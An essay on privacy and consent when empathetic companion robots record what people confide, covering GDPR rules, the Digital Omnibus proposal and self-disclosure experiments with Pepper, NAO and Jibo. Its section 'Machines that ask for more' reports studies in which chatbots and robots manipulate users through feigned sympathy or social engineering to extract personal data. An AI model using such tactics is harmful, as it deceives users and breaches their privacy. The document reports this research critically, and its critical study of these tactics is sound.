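# The Ethics of Personal Data Recorded by Empathetic Robots

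## What an empathetic robot records and how its use of data is judged

An empathetic robot is a physical machine that talks with people and responds to their emotions, whether or not it feels anything. Some models sit on a table and have little more than a voice, a screen for a face and a head that turns. Others, such as the child-sized humanoid Pepper, have arms and wheels. Manufacturers offer them as companions for older people, playmates and tutors for children, and listeners for people under strain. To do this, the robot has to hear the person in front of it and usually see them too. Experiments show that people confide in such robots.

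The ethical questions are mostly familiar from medicine and data protection: whether the person agreed, how much data the company needed to collect, how long it may keep the data and what else it may do with it. Robots make these questions harder because of where they record and how they encourage people to talk. The issues are probably easiest to see by following what happens to a single sentence spoken to a robot.

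### One remark, from microphone to server

Suppose a woman who lives alone tells the robot on her table, "My sister died last month and I can't sleep." Products differ, but a robot built on a language model would handle the remark roughly as follows.

The robot's microphones are on before anyone speaks because it can't know in advance when someone will. A small program on the robot checks the incoming sound for a wake word or the start of speech, and overwrites the sound every few seconds until it detects one. The robot then starts keeping what it records. At 16,000 samples a second and two bytes a sample, a common setting for speech, a four-second remark takes up 128,000 bytes. The camera adds perhaps a hundred frames of the speaker's face and whatever is behind it, which might be pill boxes or a visiting neighbour.

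Speech-recognition software turns the sound into text. The text has 43 characters and is about three thousand times smaller than the sound recording, but it keeps almost everything private about the remark. A company that deletes the audio and keeps the text still has a record of her bereavement. Other software may measure the pitch of her voice, the length of her pauses and the movement of points around her mouth and eyes, and convert these measurements into a label such as "sad", with a score attached.

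The text, and perhaps the label, then goes to a language model, the kind of program that runs a chatbot. The model also receives the developer's instructions, the last few minutes of conversation and any stored notes that seem relevant. It produces a reply, which a speech synthesiser reads aloud. In many systems, software also picks out facts worth keeping and writes them to a database, so that next week the robot can ask her how she is sleeping. She may well like that, but it also means that a passing remark has been stored in a file about her.

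Rueben, Aroyo and colleagues sort robots into three groups by where they process data in *Themes and Research Directions in Privacy-Sensitive Robotics*, a research agenda that grew out of a 2017 workshop in Vienna. In their account, a Roomba vacuum cleaner processes data onboard, the toy robot Cozmo needs a phone or computer nearby but no internet connection, and Pepper and the talking doll Hello Barbie depend on outside servers, usually in the cloud. A cloud server, they point out, could be anywhere in the world and could belong to a third company. Onboard processing seems to them the best for privacy, though it may reduce performance. That drawback has shrunk since they wrote, because small language models now run on ordinary consumer hardware, but the most capable models still run in data centres.

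The remark can leave four layers of data behind it.

| Layer | What the remark leaves | Who may hold it |
|---|---|---|
| Raw recording | Four seconds of sound and about a hundred video frames | The robot itself; its maker; a cloud host; a speech-recognition supplier; staff who check errors |
| Transcript | 43 characters, with a time and an account number | The maker; the language-model company; a cloud host; relatives or carers, if an app shows them conversations |
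| Derived measurements | Pitch, pauses, facial movements, a label such as "sad" | The maker; a supplier of emotion-analysis software; research partners |
| Profile | "Sister died recently. Sleeps badly. Probably lives alone." | The maker; an employer or care service that supplied the robot; whoever later buys the database |

The transcript and the measurements are derived data, which software computes from the recording and which remain after someone deletes it. The profile can include guesses about things she never said, such as "probably lives alone". The accuracy of such guesses is a separate question. A robot can also reveal what is in a profile without a security breach. Rueben and colleagues imagine a robot that learns a family's habits and then displays them at a dinner party. A robot that asked about her insomnia in front of the neighbour would reveal private information in much the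 same way.

### What the GDPR asks

Most of the terms for judging these layers come from the European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), or GDPR. Article 4 defines personal data as any information about a person who can be identified, directly or indirectly, and processing as almost anything one can do with that data, from collection to erasure. All four layers count as personal data as long as someone can link them to the woman. The regulation does not cover her dead sister, though member states may protect the dead in their own laws. If she mentions a living brother, he has rights over the recorded data about him, even though he took no part in the conversation.

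Most of the duties fall on the controller, the party that decides why and how to use the data, which is normally the robot's maker. A hosting company that only stores files on the maker's instructions is a processor and has lighter duties. If the language-model company uses the transcript to improve its own products, it becomes a controller too, because it is deciding for itself why to use the data.

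Article 6 requires every controller to have one of six legal grounds for processing data. Besides consent, these include processing that a contract with the person requires, and processing for a legitimate interest that the person's own interests do not override. So the maker can argue that it doesn't need her consent to turn her remark into a reply, because she paid for replies.

Where a company does rely on consent, Article 4 of the GDPR requires it to be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous, and shown by a statement or a clear action. Article 7 adds that the company must be able to prove the consent, and that withdrawing it must be as easy as giving it. The article also casts doubt on consent that a company makes a condition of a service when the service does not need the data. A robot can make these requirements harder to meet. The woman may have tapped "accept" while setting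 the machine up in March, when she could hardly have known that she would be confiding in it about her sister in October. A machine designed to put her at ease does not prompt her to think again about what she agreed to.

The principles in Article 5 apply whatever the legal ground. Purpose limitation means that the company must state its purposes when it collects the data and may not later use the data in ways incompatible with them. Using data for a purpose other than the one for which the person gave it is commonly called secondary use, and the GDPR allows some of it. Unless the person has consented to the new use or a law provides for it, the company must weigh, under Article 6, how closely the new purpose relates to the old one, the relationship in which it collected the data, how sensitive the data are, how the new use might affect the person, and what safeguards exist. Using the recording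 to fix a fault in speech recognition might be compatible with the original purpose, but using it to sell her a sleeping aid is much less likely to be.

Data minimisation limits the company to data that are adequate, relevant and necessary for the purpose. This should substantially limit what a robot collects and keeps, because much of what it gathers is used for only one step. The software needs the sound for only a second or two to turn it into text, and a conversation may not need the video at all. But the company defines the purpose, and a broad one, such as providing "a companion who really knows you", can make nearly all the data seem necessary.

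The retention rule has the same weakness. Article 5 lets a company keep data in identifiable form only for as long as the purpose requires, without specifying a number of days. Companionship, unlike parcel delivery, has no natural end, so it isn't obvious how long a company should keep what a user told a robot about a dead sister.

Article 4 defines profiling as automated processing that evaluates a person, for instance by analysing or predicting their health, preferences, reliability or behaviour. Storing a user's remark that her sister died is not profiling in itself, but software that concludes from the remark that the user is at risk of depression, or likely to want company at night, is profiling her.

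### When a face or a voice counts as sensitive

Article 9 sets stricter rules for special categories of data, which include data about health, religious and political beliefs, sex life and sexual orientation, as well as biometric data used to identify a person uniquely. It prohibits processing such data unless an exception applies, and the exception a robot company would most likely need is explicit consent.

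Under the GDPR, a recording of a face or voice becomes biometric data only through specific technical processing that allows or confirms unique identification, and Article 9 covers biometric data only when the purpose is identification. An ordinary video of a woman at her table is therefore ordinary personal data. If the robot computes a template of her face to tell her from her neighbour, the template is special category data. If other software uses the same video to estimate that the corners of her mouth have dropped, the biometric rule does not apply, because the software does not identify anyone.

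"I can't sleep", attached to her account, very plausibly also falls under Article 9 as health data, in both the recording and the transcript, because it reveals something about her physical or mental state. If so, the maker cannot rely on a contract alone, which may be a sufficient ground under Article 6 but is not among the exceptions in Article 9. In a 2022 Lithuanian case, the EU's Court of Justice read Article 9's list of sensitive data broadly, holding that it can cover data that reveal a sensitive fact only by inference. On that reading, a depression score computed from her voice is health data.

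It is less certain that Article 9 covers a sadness score, because people can be sad without being ill and a company can say that its label describes a passing mood. Which rules apply may therefore depend on the wording of the label, even when the microphone and the measurements of pitch and pause are the same. Emotion reading that neither identifies anyone nor points to an illness or another listed trait still has to satisfy Articles 5 and 6, but the prohibition in Article 9 does not apply. This leaves a large gap in the rules for robots that are sold on their ability to respond to feelings.

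### The Digital Omnibus

None of these definitions has changed as of early December 2026, but a proposal to amend the GDPR is well advanced. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify the EU's digital laws. The law firm Osborne Clarke's *General Data Protection Regulation and Digital Omnibus* (2025) marks the proposed amendments in the text of the regulation. The member states' governments agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026, as the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced. Talks can start only once the European Parliament has settled its own position. In August, the digital rights network EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus is going on summer break your rights are not* reported that parliamentary committees were still working on a draft and that political groups partly disagreed. On 17 November the journalist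 Muna Turki, in netzpolitik.org's *Digitaler Omnibus* (2026), still described the changes as planned.

The Commission had wanted to change the definition of personal data so that information would not count as personal for an organisation without means reasonably likely to identify the person. An analytics firm that received the woman's transcript under a code number, without the key, could then have treated it as outside the GDPR. The governments removed this change from a June draft, the Council of the EU's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026). White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the October position keeps the existing definition. That does not settle every such case, because the Court of Justice already considers a recipient's means of identification.

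The package would also add exceptions to Article 9, including one for sensitive data that turn up incidentally when companies develop and operate AI systems. The June draft denies this exception for sensitive data that people give to a system already in use, which would clearly include sensitive remarks to a robot in a kitchen. Agence Europe's *Cyprus Presidency of EU Council presents revised proposal on simplification of GDPR* had earlier described this limit using the word "prompts".

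Another exception would let companies verify a claimed identity with biometric data, provided the person keeps sole control of the data or of the means to unlock them. The EU's data protection authorities welcomed that idea, according to SCL's *EDPB and EDPS issue opinion on Digital Omnibus*. The exception would help companies whose robots check an owner's face against one encrypted template on the device. It would probably not cover a robot that works out which of four family members is speaking, because the robot compares one voice with several stored ones, which the Council of the EU draft classes as identification.

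The campaign group noyb, led by Max Schrems, makes the loudest objection, which is to a different clause. Its *AI* (2026) argues that the October text presumes a legitimate interest whenever a company uses personal data "in the context of AI", so that no company would have to ask for consent. If that is right, a company would find it much easier to train its next model on ordinary conversations with a robot. The more guarded June draft allowed companies to rely on legitimate interest "where appropriate", and not where the person's interests outweigh the company's, particularly if the person is a child. Nobody yet knows how courts would read the final clause, and Parliament may still change it.

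### The norms of the setting

Data protection law requires a company to state its purpose for using personal data and to have a legal ground for doing so. Someone who feels betrayed by a machine is usually more concerned with whether the information ended up with people she would have expected to have it. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum built her theory of privacy, contextual integrity, on that concern. It holds that information should flow according to the norms of the setting in which someone shared it.

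Nissenbaum describes a flow of information by five features: whom the information is about, who sends it, who receives it, what kind of information it is, and the terms on which it passes, such as confidence or legal duty. Changing any one of them can make a proper flow improper. If the woman tells her doctor that she can't sleep, nobody minds the doctor telling a specialist, but telling her employer the same thing would be a breach. Because the theory applies even when information isn't secret or in a listed category, it handles emotion reading better than Article 9 does. A "sad" label serves the conversation if the robot uses it only to shape its next sentence, but giving the label to an insurer would violate the norms under which she was speaking.

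It is hard to say which setting a robot belongs to. A user talks to it much as she would to a friend, and friends do not keep transcripts. A therapist keeps notes, but under a duty of confidence. The contract the user accepted is probably a software licence, and software companies routinely collect usage data. Nissenbaum's theory starts from settled norms, and machines that console people are too new for any to have settled. Rueben and colleagues say that nobody knows whether theories of privacy between humans extend to robots, and that building a robot that recognises different contexts and respects the rules of each would be completely new research. A fair default would be to hold the company to the norms of the setting that its robot's design evokes, because the company chose the design and benefits from the candour it produces.

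### Why a robot is different from a phone

Like a robot, a phone has a microphone, a camera and a connection to someone else's servers. The legal scholar Ryan Calo gave three reasons for treating robots separately, which Rueben and colleagues list as direct surveillance, increased access and social meaning.

Direct surveillance is a concern because a robot carries sensors on a body that can turn or travel. This matters much more for a machine on wheels than for one that never leaves the table. Increased access means that a connected robot gives hackers, police and litigants a new way into the home, which used to be hard to see into. Rueben and colleagues cite the hijacking of Hello Barbie, which turned the doll into a device for spying on children. Smart speakers and phones share this problem, so increased access alone does not show that robots raise a distinct privacy concern.

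Social meaning matters more. People respond to a robot as if someone were there, which affects what they tell it and creates a kind of information that hardly existed before. The robot can record whether the woman says good night to it, apologises to it or shouts at it, and this behaviour reveals something about her.

The same point emerges from a broader scheme by Rueben and colleagues, which divides privacy into four kinds. Informational privacy concerns personal information; physical privacy, one's space or territory; psychological privacy, thoughts and values; and social privacy, interactions with others and influence from them. Christoph Lutz, one of those colleagues, later reviewed the literature on social robots with others and concluded that the robots affect all four kinds, because they act with some autonomy and people can bond with them. A robot that rolls up to the bedroom door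 intrudes on physical privacy even with its camera off. One that nudges the woman towards a particular view of her grief affects her psychological privacy, and one that gradually replaces phone calls to her brother affects her social privacy.

Researchers have raised concerns that go beyond the data itself. In *Concerns and Values in Human-Robot Interactions*, Abbo, Belpaeme and Spitale (2025) reviewed 43 publications on social robots and grouped their privacy concerns under the consent of bystanders, the intrusion of a constant presence into private spaces, and profiling. Only one of the publications had the home, the most important setting for companion robots, as its main topic, while 24 dealt with healthcare.

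The robot ethicist Tom Coggins nonetheless thinks that the field's basic idea of privacy is too narrow. He argues that robot ethics generally treats privacy as the appropriate distribution of information, which is close to Nissenbaum's own formula, and so can recognise only informational harms. But people also need to withdraw from company now and then, and a robot that successfully simulates another person can interfere with this by making its owner feel accompanied when she wants to be alone. Calo had already raised the loss of solitude under the heading of social meaning. Coggins objects that researchers who discuss such effects rarely call them privacy problems.

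The objection is a good one, and it applies most strongly to the robots that work best. If a robot stored nothing and sent nothing anywhere, there would be no grounds for complaint on an account concerned only with information, but Coggins would still object. The remedies also differ, since a switch she trusts or a door she can close might help the woman, while deleting files would not. Both concerns apply when she believes she is alone. People cry then, or talk to themselves, or rehearse an argument with someone who has died, and a robot whose microphones stay on can record all of that as easily as anything she meant to tell it.

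## Experiments on why people confide in robots

Self-disclosure means telling another party personal facts, feelings or experiences they would not otherwise know. Between friends it is usually mutual and deepens slowly, but people also confide in robots, which have no experiences of their own to share. Researchers have measured how much people disclose, to which machines and in what moods, mostly in the hope of helping those who have nobody else to talk to. The same measurements suggest how much a company could learn through a robot that listens well, and are relevant to whether its users are in a position to agree to that.

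### Ten conversations with Pepper

*Building Long-Term Human–Robot Relationships* (Laban, Kappas and colleagues, 2023) followed 39 adults in Great Britain who each talked to Pepper ten times over five weeks, in video calls of five to ten minutes. Pepper asked how their day or week had gone, then asked two questions about a topic such as work, money, relationships or mental health. It answered with stock phrases, telling people that it was happy or sorry to hear their news and thanking them for sharing it. An experimenter sitting behind the robot chose each line by pressing a key, a method known as Wizard of Oz. The participants learned this only after the study ended.

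Participants' answers roughly doubled in length, from about 20 seconds in the first conversation to 39 in the tenth on the fitted trend. Each session added about two seconds and five words to the average answer. Participants also felt they were disclosing more and came to see Pepper as warmer and more competent, although its repertoire had not changed. Framing the questions around the Covid-19 pandemic for one of the two groups made no measurable difference to how much people said. Differences between people were far larger than the change over time, and session number and framing together explained only about 4 per cent of the variation in length.

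*Coping with Emotional Distress via Self-Disclosure to Robots* (Laban, Morrison and colleagues, 2025) repeated the experiment with 34 informal caregivers, who look after a relative or friend without pay. Caregivers often hide their worries from the person they care for and seldom get to talk about themselves. Their answers grew by nearly three seconds and between six and seven words each session, faster than in the first study.

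This is surprising because people tend to lose interest in a robot once the novelty has gone. The researchers interpreted the growth as a sign of rapport but conceded that five weeks might still fall within the novelty period. The growth may also be due to payment, since participants earned £3 a session and a £20 bonus for finishing, or to participants learning what sort of answer was expected. Since nobody answered the same questions from a plain screen, the studies can't show how much of the growth was due to the robot.

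Longer answers are not necessarily more intimate, since a person can describe a holiday at length without revealing anything private. Laban and colleagues cite earlier research in which people who said more also said more personal things, but they acknowledge that they measured only how much the caregivers told Pepper. They left the content of the 993 recorded answers for later study.

### What the participants gained

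In both studies people felt better after talking to Pepper than before. On a seven-point scale, average mood rose from 5.35 to 5.75 in the first study and from 4.90 to 5.24 among the caregivers. Over the weeks, participants in both studies found Pepper's replies more comforting and reported less loneliness. The caregivers' loneliness fell by about half a point out of seven over the ten sessions. They were also less stressed at the fifth and tenth sessions than before the study began, and by the end they reported accepting their situation more, seeing it more positively and blaming other people less. Their caregiving burden did not change, as would be expected given that Pepper did not help with the care.

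Any judgement about the data should take these benefits into account. For someone who spends all day caring for a sick husband, ten minutes with Pepper may be the only time anyone asks how she is. Talking may also have helped regardless of what Pepper said, because putting feelings into words tends to make them less intense.

The evidence is still thin. The caregiver study had no control group, so regular appointments with anyone, or just filling in questionnaires about one's feelings, might have produced some of the same benefits. The researchers tested nine ways of coping and found changes in three, with p-values between 0.024 and 0.047, but none would remain significant after the usual correction for running nine tests. Only three of the 73 people in the two studies lived alone, which seriously limits what can be learned from them about how companion robots affect isolated people.

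Laban and colleagues also worry that caregivers could come to depend on a robot that is always available and neglect their own ways of managing distress. They would rather introduce such robots in supervised public settings than in private homes. Following that advice would also help protect the data, because clinics already have duties of confidentiality that don't apply in a home.

### Who says the most

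In a second analysis of the first study, *Opening Up to Social Robots*, Laban, Kappas and colleagues (2023) compared the length of 1,160 answers with how the speakers had been feeling. People gave longer answers when they were lonelier, by about 6 per cent for each point on the loneliness scale, and when their mood was lower, by about 5 per cent for each point. Introverts said more than extraverts. Stressed people also said slightly more, but this relationship reversed once the analysis allowed for mood, loneliness and the other measures. The researchers suspect that the measures overlap too much to separate.

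How comforting people found Pepper was the best predictor of how long their answers were. Each additional point on the seven-point comfort scale was associated with answers that lasted 13 per cent longer and contained 16 per cent more words. Comfort may make people talk more, or talkative people may be more easily comforted. The regression also treats the 1,160 answers as independent, although they came from only 39 people, so its estimates are less certain than they look.

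If the pattern holds, people tell a robot most when they most need a listener, which is probably also when they are least inclined to think about a privacy policy. A company could then collect more personal data by improving the robot's manner, without adding sensors or asking more questions. Pepper got people to confide with a few scripted expressions of sympathy. Robots built on language models can respond to what a person says, so they may well draw out more.

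### A human listener still hears more

None of this means that people prefer to confide in machines. *Tell me more! Assessing interactions with social robots from speech* (Laban, George and colleagues, 2020) reports three earlier laboratory experiments in which every participant answered questions from a person, the small humanoid robot NAO and a Google Nest Mini voice assistant, in random order. The researchers scripted all three, and the same experimenter played the human listener and secretly operated the two machines. Participants then rated how much they had disclosed to each, from 1 (not at all) to 7 (to a great extent).

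| Listener | First experiment (26 people) | Second experiment (27 people) | Third experiment (61 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 3.76 | 4.12 | 3.63 |
| NAO robot | 3.30 | 3.87 | 3.26 |
| Voice assistant | 2.84 | 2.97 | 2.98 |

The human listener ranked first every time and the robot second. Analysis of the recorded speech also showed that people disclosed more to the human overall. *Let's talk about it! subjective and objective disclosures to social robots* (2020), an early report on the first experiment, had found that people thought they told the human more, although the content of their answers showed no difference. The comparison may favor the machines, because the human listener had to follow a script and keep quiet while people answered, and a good listener would normally do better without those limits.

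This result is compatible with the five-week study, which had no human listener. Users may tell a robot less than they would tell a person in a single meeting, but still tell the robot more each time they meet it. It is unknown whether they would eventually tell it as much as they would tell a person.

Chiang, Laban and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing Self-Disclosure Themes and Semantics to a Human, a Robot*, later reexamined the transcripts to see whether people had told the three listeners different kinds of things. They used software to sort the answers by meaning into themes, such as family relationships or money, and found no significant difference between the listeners in how often each theme came up. The finding is little evidence of what people would bring up by themselves, because the experimenters had chosen the questions and divided them evenly among the listeners, and someone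 asked about money will usually talk about money.

### Believing that nobody is there

How much people confide depends a lot on whether they think they are talking to a person or a machine. In *It's Only a Computer*, Lucas and colleagues (2014) had participants do a health-screening interview with a virtual human, an animated woman on a screen. They told some participants that she was automated and others that a person was controlling her. To isolate the effect of this belief, they independently varied whether a person was really in control.

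People who thought they were talking to a computer reported less fear of disclosing and tried less to manage the impression they gave. They showed sadness more intensely, and observers rated them as more willing to disclose. The interviewer looked and sounded the same to everyone, so the most likely explanation is that people relaxed when they thought nobody was there to judge them.

The two experiments asked about different things, which may explain why this result seems to clash with the finding that people tell a human more. The laboratory questions about work, money and social life were fairly ordinary, and a person in the room encourages talk with nods and glances that a machine can barely match. Health screening touches on matters people are ashamed of, so having a person listen is a drawback. *Better Data from AI Users*, a field experiment with a robot that children talked to at home,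 summarizes a 2016 study by Pickard, Roster and Chen that fits this explanation. Participants preferred an on-screen avatar as the interviewer for more sensitive topics and a human for less sensitive ones. If this explanation is right, people make less small talk with a robot than with a friend, but perhaps tell it more of what they would hide from a friend.

The belief that nobody is listening can also be false. Everyone who talked to Pepper had a hidden human audience. The deception did little harm, because participants had agreed to the researchers' use of their recordings and learned about the deception afterwards. Users of a commercial robot may speak just as freely without realising that its maker's staff might hear them. In the three laboratory experiments, Laban and colleagues told participants that the voice assistant's software came from the laboratory and that the device had no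 connection to Google, an assurance that few owners of the ordinary product could expect.

### How much the body adds

Even if people mainly want a listener who won't judge them, the table suggests that a body helps a little, since NAO did better than the voice assistant in all three experiments. Sayis and Gunes (2024), in *Technology-assisted Journal Writing for Improving Student Mental Wellbeing*, found the same when 42 students wrote journals with the help of either a humanoid robot or a voice assistant. Only the students with the robot reported better moods and more disclosure over time. The report was short, the group was small, and the students rated their own disclosure.

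By contrast, a 2007 experiment by Powers and colleagues, listed in the same summary of earlier research, found that people disclosed more to a computer agent than to a humanoid robot. A robot's physical presence may make people feel watched, which would fit what Lucas and colleagues found.

The five-week studies can't settle the matter because participants saw Pepper only on a screen. Laban and colleagues defend this by citing experiments in which people behaved much the same towards a robot on video as towards one in front of them. *Knowledge Isn't Power* (Berzuk, Corcoran and colleagues, 2025) cites others in which people gave a robot in the room more personal space than an on-screen character, complied with it more and felt sorrier for it. None of those reactions is disclosure, so both sides could be right. Tests in people's homes are scarcer, although MIT researchers have recorded personal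 stories in 41 homes.

A robot's body seems to change how people speak to it. Chiang and colleagues note that participants in the earlier experiments raised the pitch of their voices for the childlike NAO and spoke more clearly to the voice assistant. A voice recording therefore contains traces of what the speaker thinks the listener is, regardless of the words spoken.

### Machines that ask for more

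Pepper asked set questions and let people say as little as they liked. Other researchers have built machines that do more to elicit answers, an idea older than social robots. In *Intimate Exchanges*, Moon (2000) had people answer questions on an ordinary desktop computer, which in some conditions gave information about itself before asking about them. Although the computer disclosed only facts about its hardware and how people used it, people gave more intimate answers when it went first. They also did so when the questions moved gradually from impersonal matters to private ones. Both effects are familiar from human conversation, where one disclosure seems to invite another. Moon published the work in a journal of consumer research, as a study of how to get information from customers.

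Berzuk and colleagues mistakenly describe Moon's machine as a social robot. Her result is more striking because people confided in a machine that only displayed text on a monitor, with no face, voice or pretence of being alive. Researchers have since programmed real robots to disclose first, as Moon's machine did. *Better Data from AI Users* tested this technique on children, and its title presents the technique as a way to get better data. *Eliciting a User's Preferences by the Self-Disclosure of Socially Assistive Robots* describes robots that disclose first to older adults at home.

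*Trust and Social Engineering in Human Robot Interaction* (Aroyo et al., 2018) describes an experiment in which a robot used social engineering, a fraudster's technique of winning someone's trust to extract information or favours. Sixty-one people played a treasure hunt for a cash prize with the child-sized humanoid iCub. The robot asked them personal questions, offered hints about where to look and later suggested that they gamble their winnings. People tended to warm to the robot, and they gave it sensitive information, followed its suggestions and gambled. Because iCub was also helping them in the game, it is difficult to say how much of this was trust and how much was ordinary cooperation with a useful partner. A company's robot would also be useful to people, so it could obtain personal information in either way.

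The largest of these experiments used chatbots. *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information* (Zhan et al., 2025) reports an experiment that randomly assigned 502 people to chatbots that either made no special effort to collect personal data or used one of several strategies to get it. Some asked outright, some offered a benefit in return, and some behaved like a sympathetic acquaintance, sharing experiences and offering support. All the data-seeking chatbots obtained more personal data than the ordinary ones, up to 12.5 times as much according to King's College London, where most of the researchers were based. Direct questions put people on their guard. The sympathetic version worked best overall because it drew out a great deal while leaving people with little sense that their privacy was at risk.

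The participants typed to a stranger in a browser for a study, so the figures won't apply exactly to home robots. But the technique should still work, because robots and chatbots now run on the same kind of language model, and makers of empathetic robots advertise the kind of sympathy that worked best. A robot designed to be kind in order to help users may seem no different to them from one designed to be kind in order to collect their data. Changing the robot's instructions on a server could turn the first into the second.

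According to *Eliciting a User's Preferences by the Self-Disclosure of Socially Assistive Robots*, properly measuring the effect of a robot's disclosures requires capturing and analysing everything people say to it, which raises serious privacy difficulties. Some researchers have managed with less data. In *Examining the Potential of Social Robots to Increase Adherence in Internet-based CBT*, lonely students spoke their answers to a NAO robot under participation numbers they had made up, and the researchers stressed that nothing would be saved after the session. A robot can evidently hold a supportive conversation under these conditions, even if it learns nothing from one session to the next.

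### Why telling people may not be enough

The usual remedy for such worries is to tell people that they are talking to a machine and what happens to their words, then let them decide. Berzuk and colleagues, who work in computer science and law at the University of Manitoba, doubt this can work for social robots.

One argument starts from informed consent in medicine, where the doctor must supply the facts and the patient must understand them and reach a decision that is really her own. A social robot interferes with both the understanding and the decision. It works by prompting people to treat it as if it were paying attention and had feelings, so any such product involves some mismatch between what it seems to be and what it is. Explaining the mismatch does not remove it, because people respond to faces and lifelike movement partly by instinct, as infants do. Adults also form attachments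 to film characters they know are invented. A user can therefore know that a robot is a machine and still feel that it cares, and she acts on that feeling when she decides what to tell it.

Their best experimental support is a 2016 study of obedience by Geiskkovitch and colleagues. Participants did a series of tedious tasks, knowing that they could quit at any time. When they tried to quit, a robot urged them to continue, and nearly half obeyed, protesting repeatedly. Many thought the robot was broken or mistaken but obeyed anyway. However, some said they obeyed because a robot could not respond to anything unexpected, so there was no point arguing with it. They were treating it as a rigid machine rather than a companion, which is nearly the opposite of what the argument needs.

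The experiments described above show that people open up to machines, sometimes because they are machines. None of them tested whether people would keep doing so when reminded who could hear them, and obeying a robot is not the same as agreeing to let a company keep one's secrets. A direct test would tell one group plainly who could hear their recordings, remind them halfway through a conversation, and see whether they said less than a group that had only ticked a consent box.

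### The comparison with therapy

There is also an objection in principle. Many people grow attached to their therapist even though they know the warmth is part of a paid service, and hardly anyone concludes that they can't consent to therapy. If a feeling that persists despite full knowledge were enough to invalidate consent, it would do so in most close relationships and in much of medicine, where frightened patients agree to operations every day.

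The objection defeats the strongest version of the argument. Berzuk and colleagues make a weaker claim, that designers should weigh the mismatch against a robot's benefits. If an adult enjoys talking to a robot, knows what it is and can stop when she likes, she has consented to the conversation, however fond of the robot she becomes.

Confiding in a robot is weak evidence that a user has consented to everything the company might do with the recording. A therapist's client doesn't know in advance what she will end up saying, but the duty of confidence covers all of it, and therapists can lose their licence for exploiting what they hear. The client also goes home after an hour and can think about whether to return. Her consent is safe to rely on largely because of these protections. A companion robot is always available, and if its licence terms reserve broad rights over future conversations,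 they leave the user unprotected when she reveals something she didn't foresee.

Berzuk and colleagues reach a similar conclusion, more persuasively, through the law of negligence. Courts impose extra duties where one party has special knowledge of or influence over another, as doctors have with patients and lawyers with clients. Canadian courts also impose them on bars. Because a bar profits from selling drinks that weaken its customers' judgement, it must take steps to keep them safe and can't use their choice to drink as a defence. By analogy, a company that makes money from a robot designed to lower people's guard would owe its users a standard of care that they couldn't waive by clicking "accept". The analogy is imperfect, since drink impairs nearly everyone and a friendly robot may leave many people's judgement intact, but it places the burden on the company that designed the robot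 to influence people.

Some users have less choice or understanding than the comparison with therapy suggests. The Manitoba researchers discuss a NAO robot used with an autistic child. The parents must accept the terms as written or go without the robot, and they may feel obliged to accept if they think their child needs it. The child may tell the robot secrets without understanding that it could pass them on to adults.

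### Two goals for designers

One design goal Berzuk and colleagues propose is to narrow the gap between what a robot can do and what people think it can do. They accept that no social robot can close this gap entirely, so they suggest being as open as possible about the remaining gap and limiting it to matters that have little bearing on the user's decision to consent.

Berzuk and colleagues use a distinction from the philosopher John Danaher that might apply to recording, between robots that seem to have abilities they lack and robots that hide abilities they have. A robot with painted eyes only seems to see, and people who overestimate it will, if anything, be too careful. A robot that turns its eyes away while a camera in the side of its head keeps filming hides its ability to see, so people become less careful. Danaher regards hiding an ability as a kind of betrayal. On this view, a maker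 could let its robot smile without feeling anything, but closed eyes would have to mean that every camera was off. Berzuk and colleagues add that exaggerated abilities can also do harm, because people who think a robot is cleverer than it is may trust it too much.

The other goal is to protect the user's freedom to decide. Every product influences its users somehow, so the researchers ask designers to anticipate these effects rather than prevent them. Above all, they ask designers to avoid anything that compromises the user's decision whether to interact with the robot at all. A robot that acted hurt when its owner tried to turn it off would presumably compromise that decision.

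Both goals are loose, and neither includes a way to check whether a given user's consent was good enough. The experiments suggest that it would help for the robot to remind users which people and companies can hear or read what they are about to say. Reminding them now and then that the robot is only a machine would be less useful and, judging by what Lucas and colleagues found, could lead them to say more.

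## A study that recorded personal stories in 41 homes

Most of the experiments on confiding in robots took place in laboratories or over video calls. For *EmpathicStories++*, Shen, Kim and colleagues (2024) instead put robots into homes across the United States for a month and recorded what people told them. They deployed 46 robots, and 41 participants completed 269 sessions, which produced 53 hours of video and sound, with transcripts. Participants also answered questionnaires about their personality, wellbeing and how connected they felt to other people. The researchers, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), wanted other laboratories to use the material to build software that models empathy.

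An ethics board approved the study, and the participants explicitly agreed to data sharing. People who buy a robot can't count on that much protection. In *Designing Commercial Therapeutic Robots for Privacy Preserving Systems and Ethical Research Practices*, Sedenberg, Chuang and Mulligan (2016) point out that American rules on research ethics mostly stop applying once a therapeutic robot leaves the laboratory or clinic, even if its manufacturer keeps experimenting on customers. Any problem that persists in the MIT study is therefore likely to be worse in a commercial product.

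### Twelve minutes with Jibo

The robot was Jibo, a tabletop companion with a screen for a face and a body that swivels, but no arms or wheels. It came on a stand with a tablet, a small computer, a microphone and a webcam. *Social Robots as Social Proxies for Fostering Connection and Empathy Towards Humanity* (Shen, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes the same deployment in more detail, including the instructions for ChatGPT, which wrote Jibo's side of the conversation.

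Each session began with small talk about the participant's day or the previous conversation. Jibo then asked for a story, either one from a paper journal the researchers supplied or whatever was on the participant's mind. It responded sympathetically and summarised three stories by other people, which a matching program had picked as emotionally similar. The participant read the full stories on the tablet and rated their empathy towards each on a slider from 1 to 5.

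Jibo then discussed one of the stories with the participant. The discussion was modelled on narrative therapy, which encourages people to step back from their experiences by treating them as stories. Jibo asked how the participant related to the narrator, what the narrator was feeling, what might comfort someone in that situation and what the participant could apply to their own life. It ended with a recap and thanked the participant. Sessions lasted 12 minutes on average.

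Participants received $60 for twelve sessions, or $5 a session. That probably didn't push many people into revealing things against their better judgement, but it may have led a few to continue after they had grown uneasy.

During set-up, the researchers explained when the station would record, and a blue ring light on Jibo showed when it was listening. They recorded only during sessions. This limit probably protected participants more than any other part of the design, since it kept the average recording to under 80 minutes per person even though the robot was in the house day and night for a month.

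However, Jibo stayed available between sessions for games and chat. One participant, P13, had the impression that the cameras came on every six hours and called this "probably the only discomfort". Whether or not P13 was right, the light had not removed the doubt, since a light that is off reassures people only if they believe the camera can't run without it.

### Where the data went

| Data | Where it went |
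|---|---|
| Video and sound of each session | A private server run by the laboratory |
| Live speech | AssemblyAI, a speech-recognition company, which returned text |
| Transcripts | Firebase, a Google database service, or the institution's own server (the accounts differ) |
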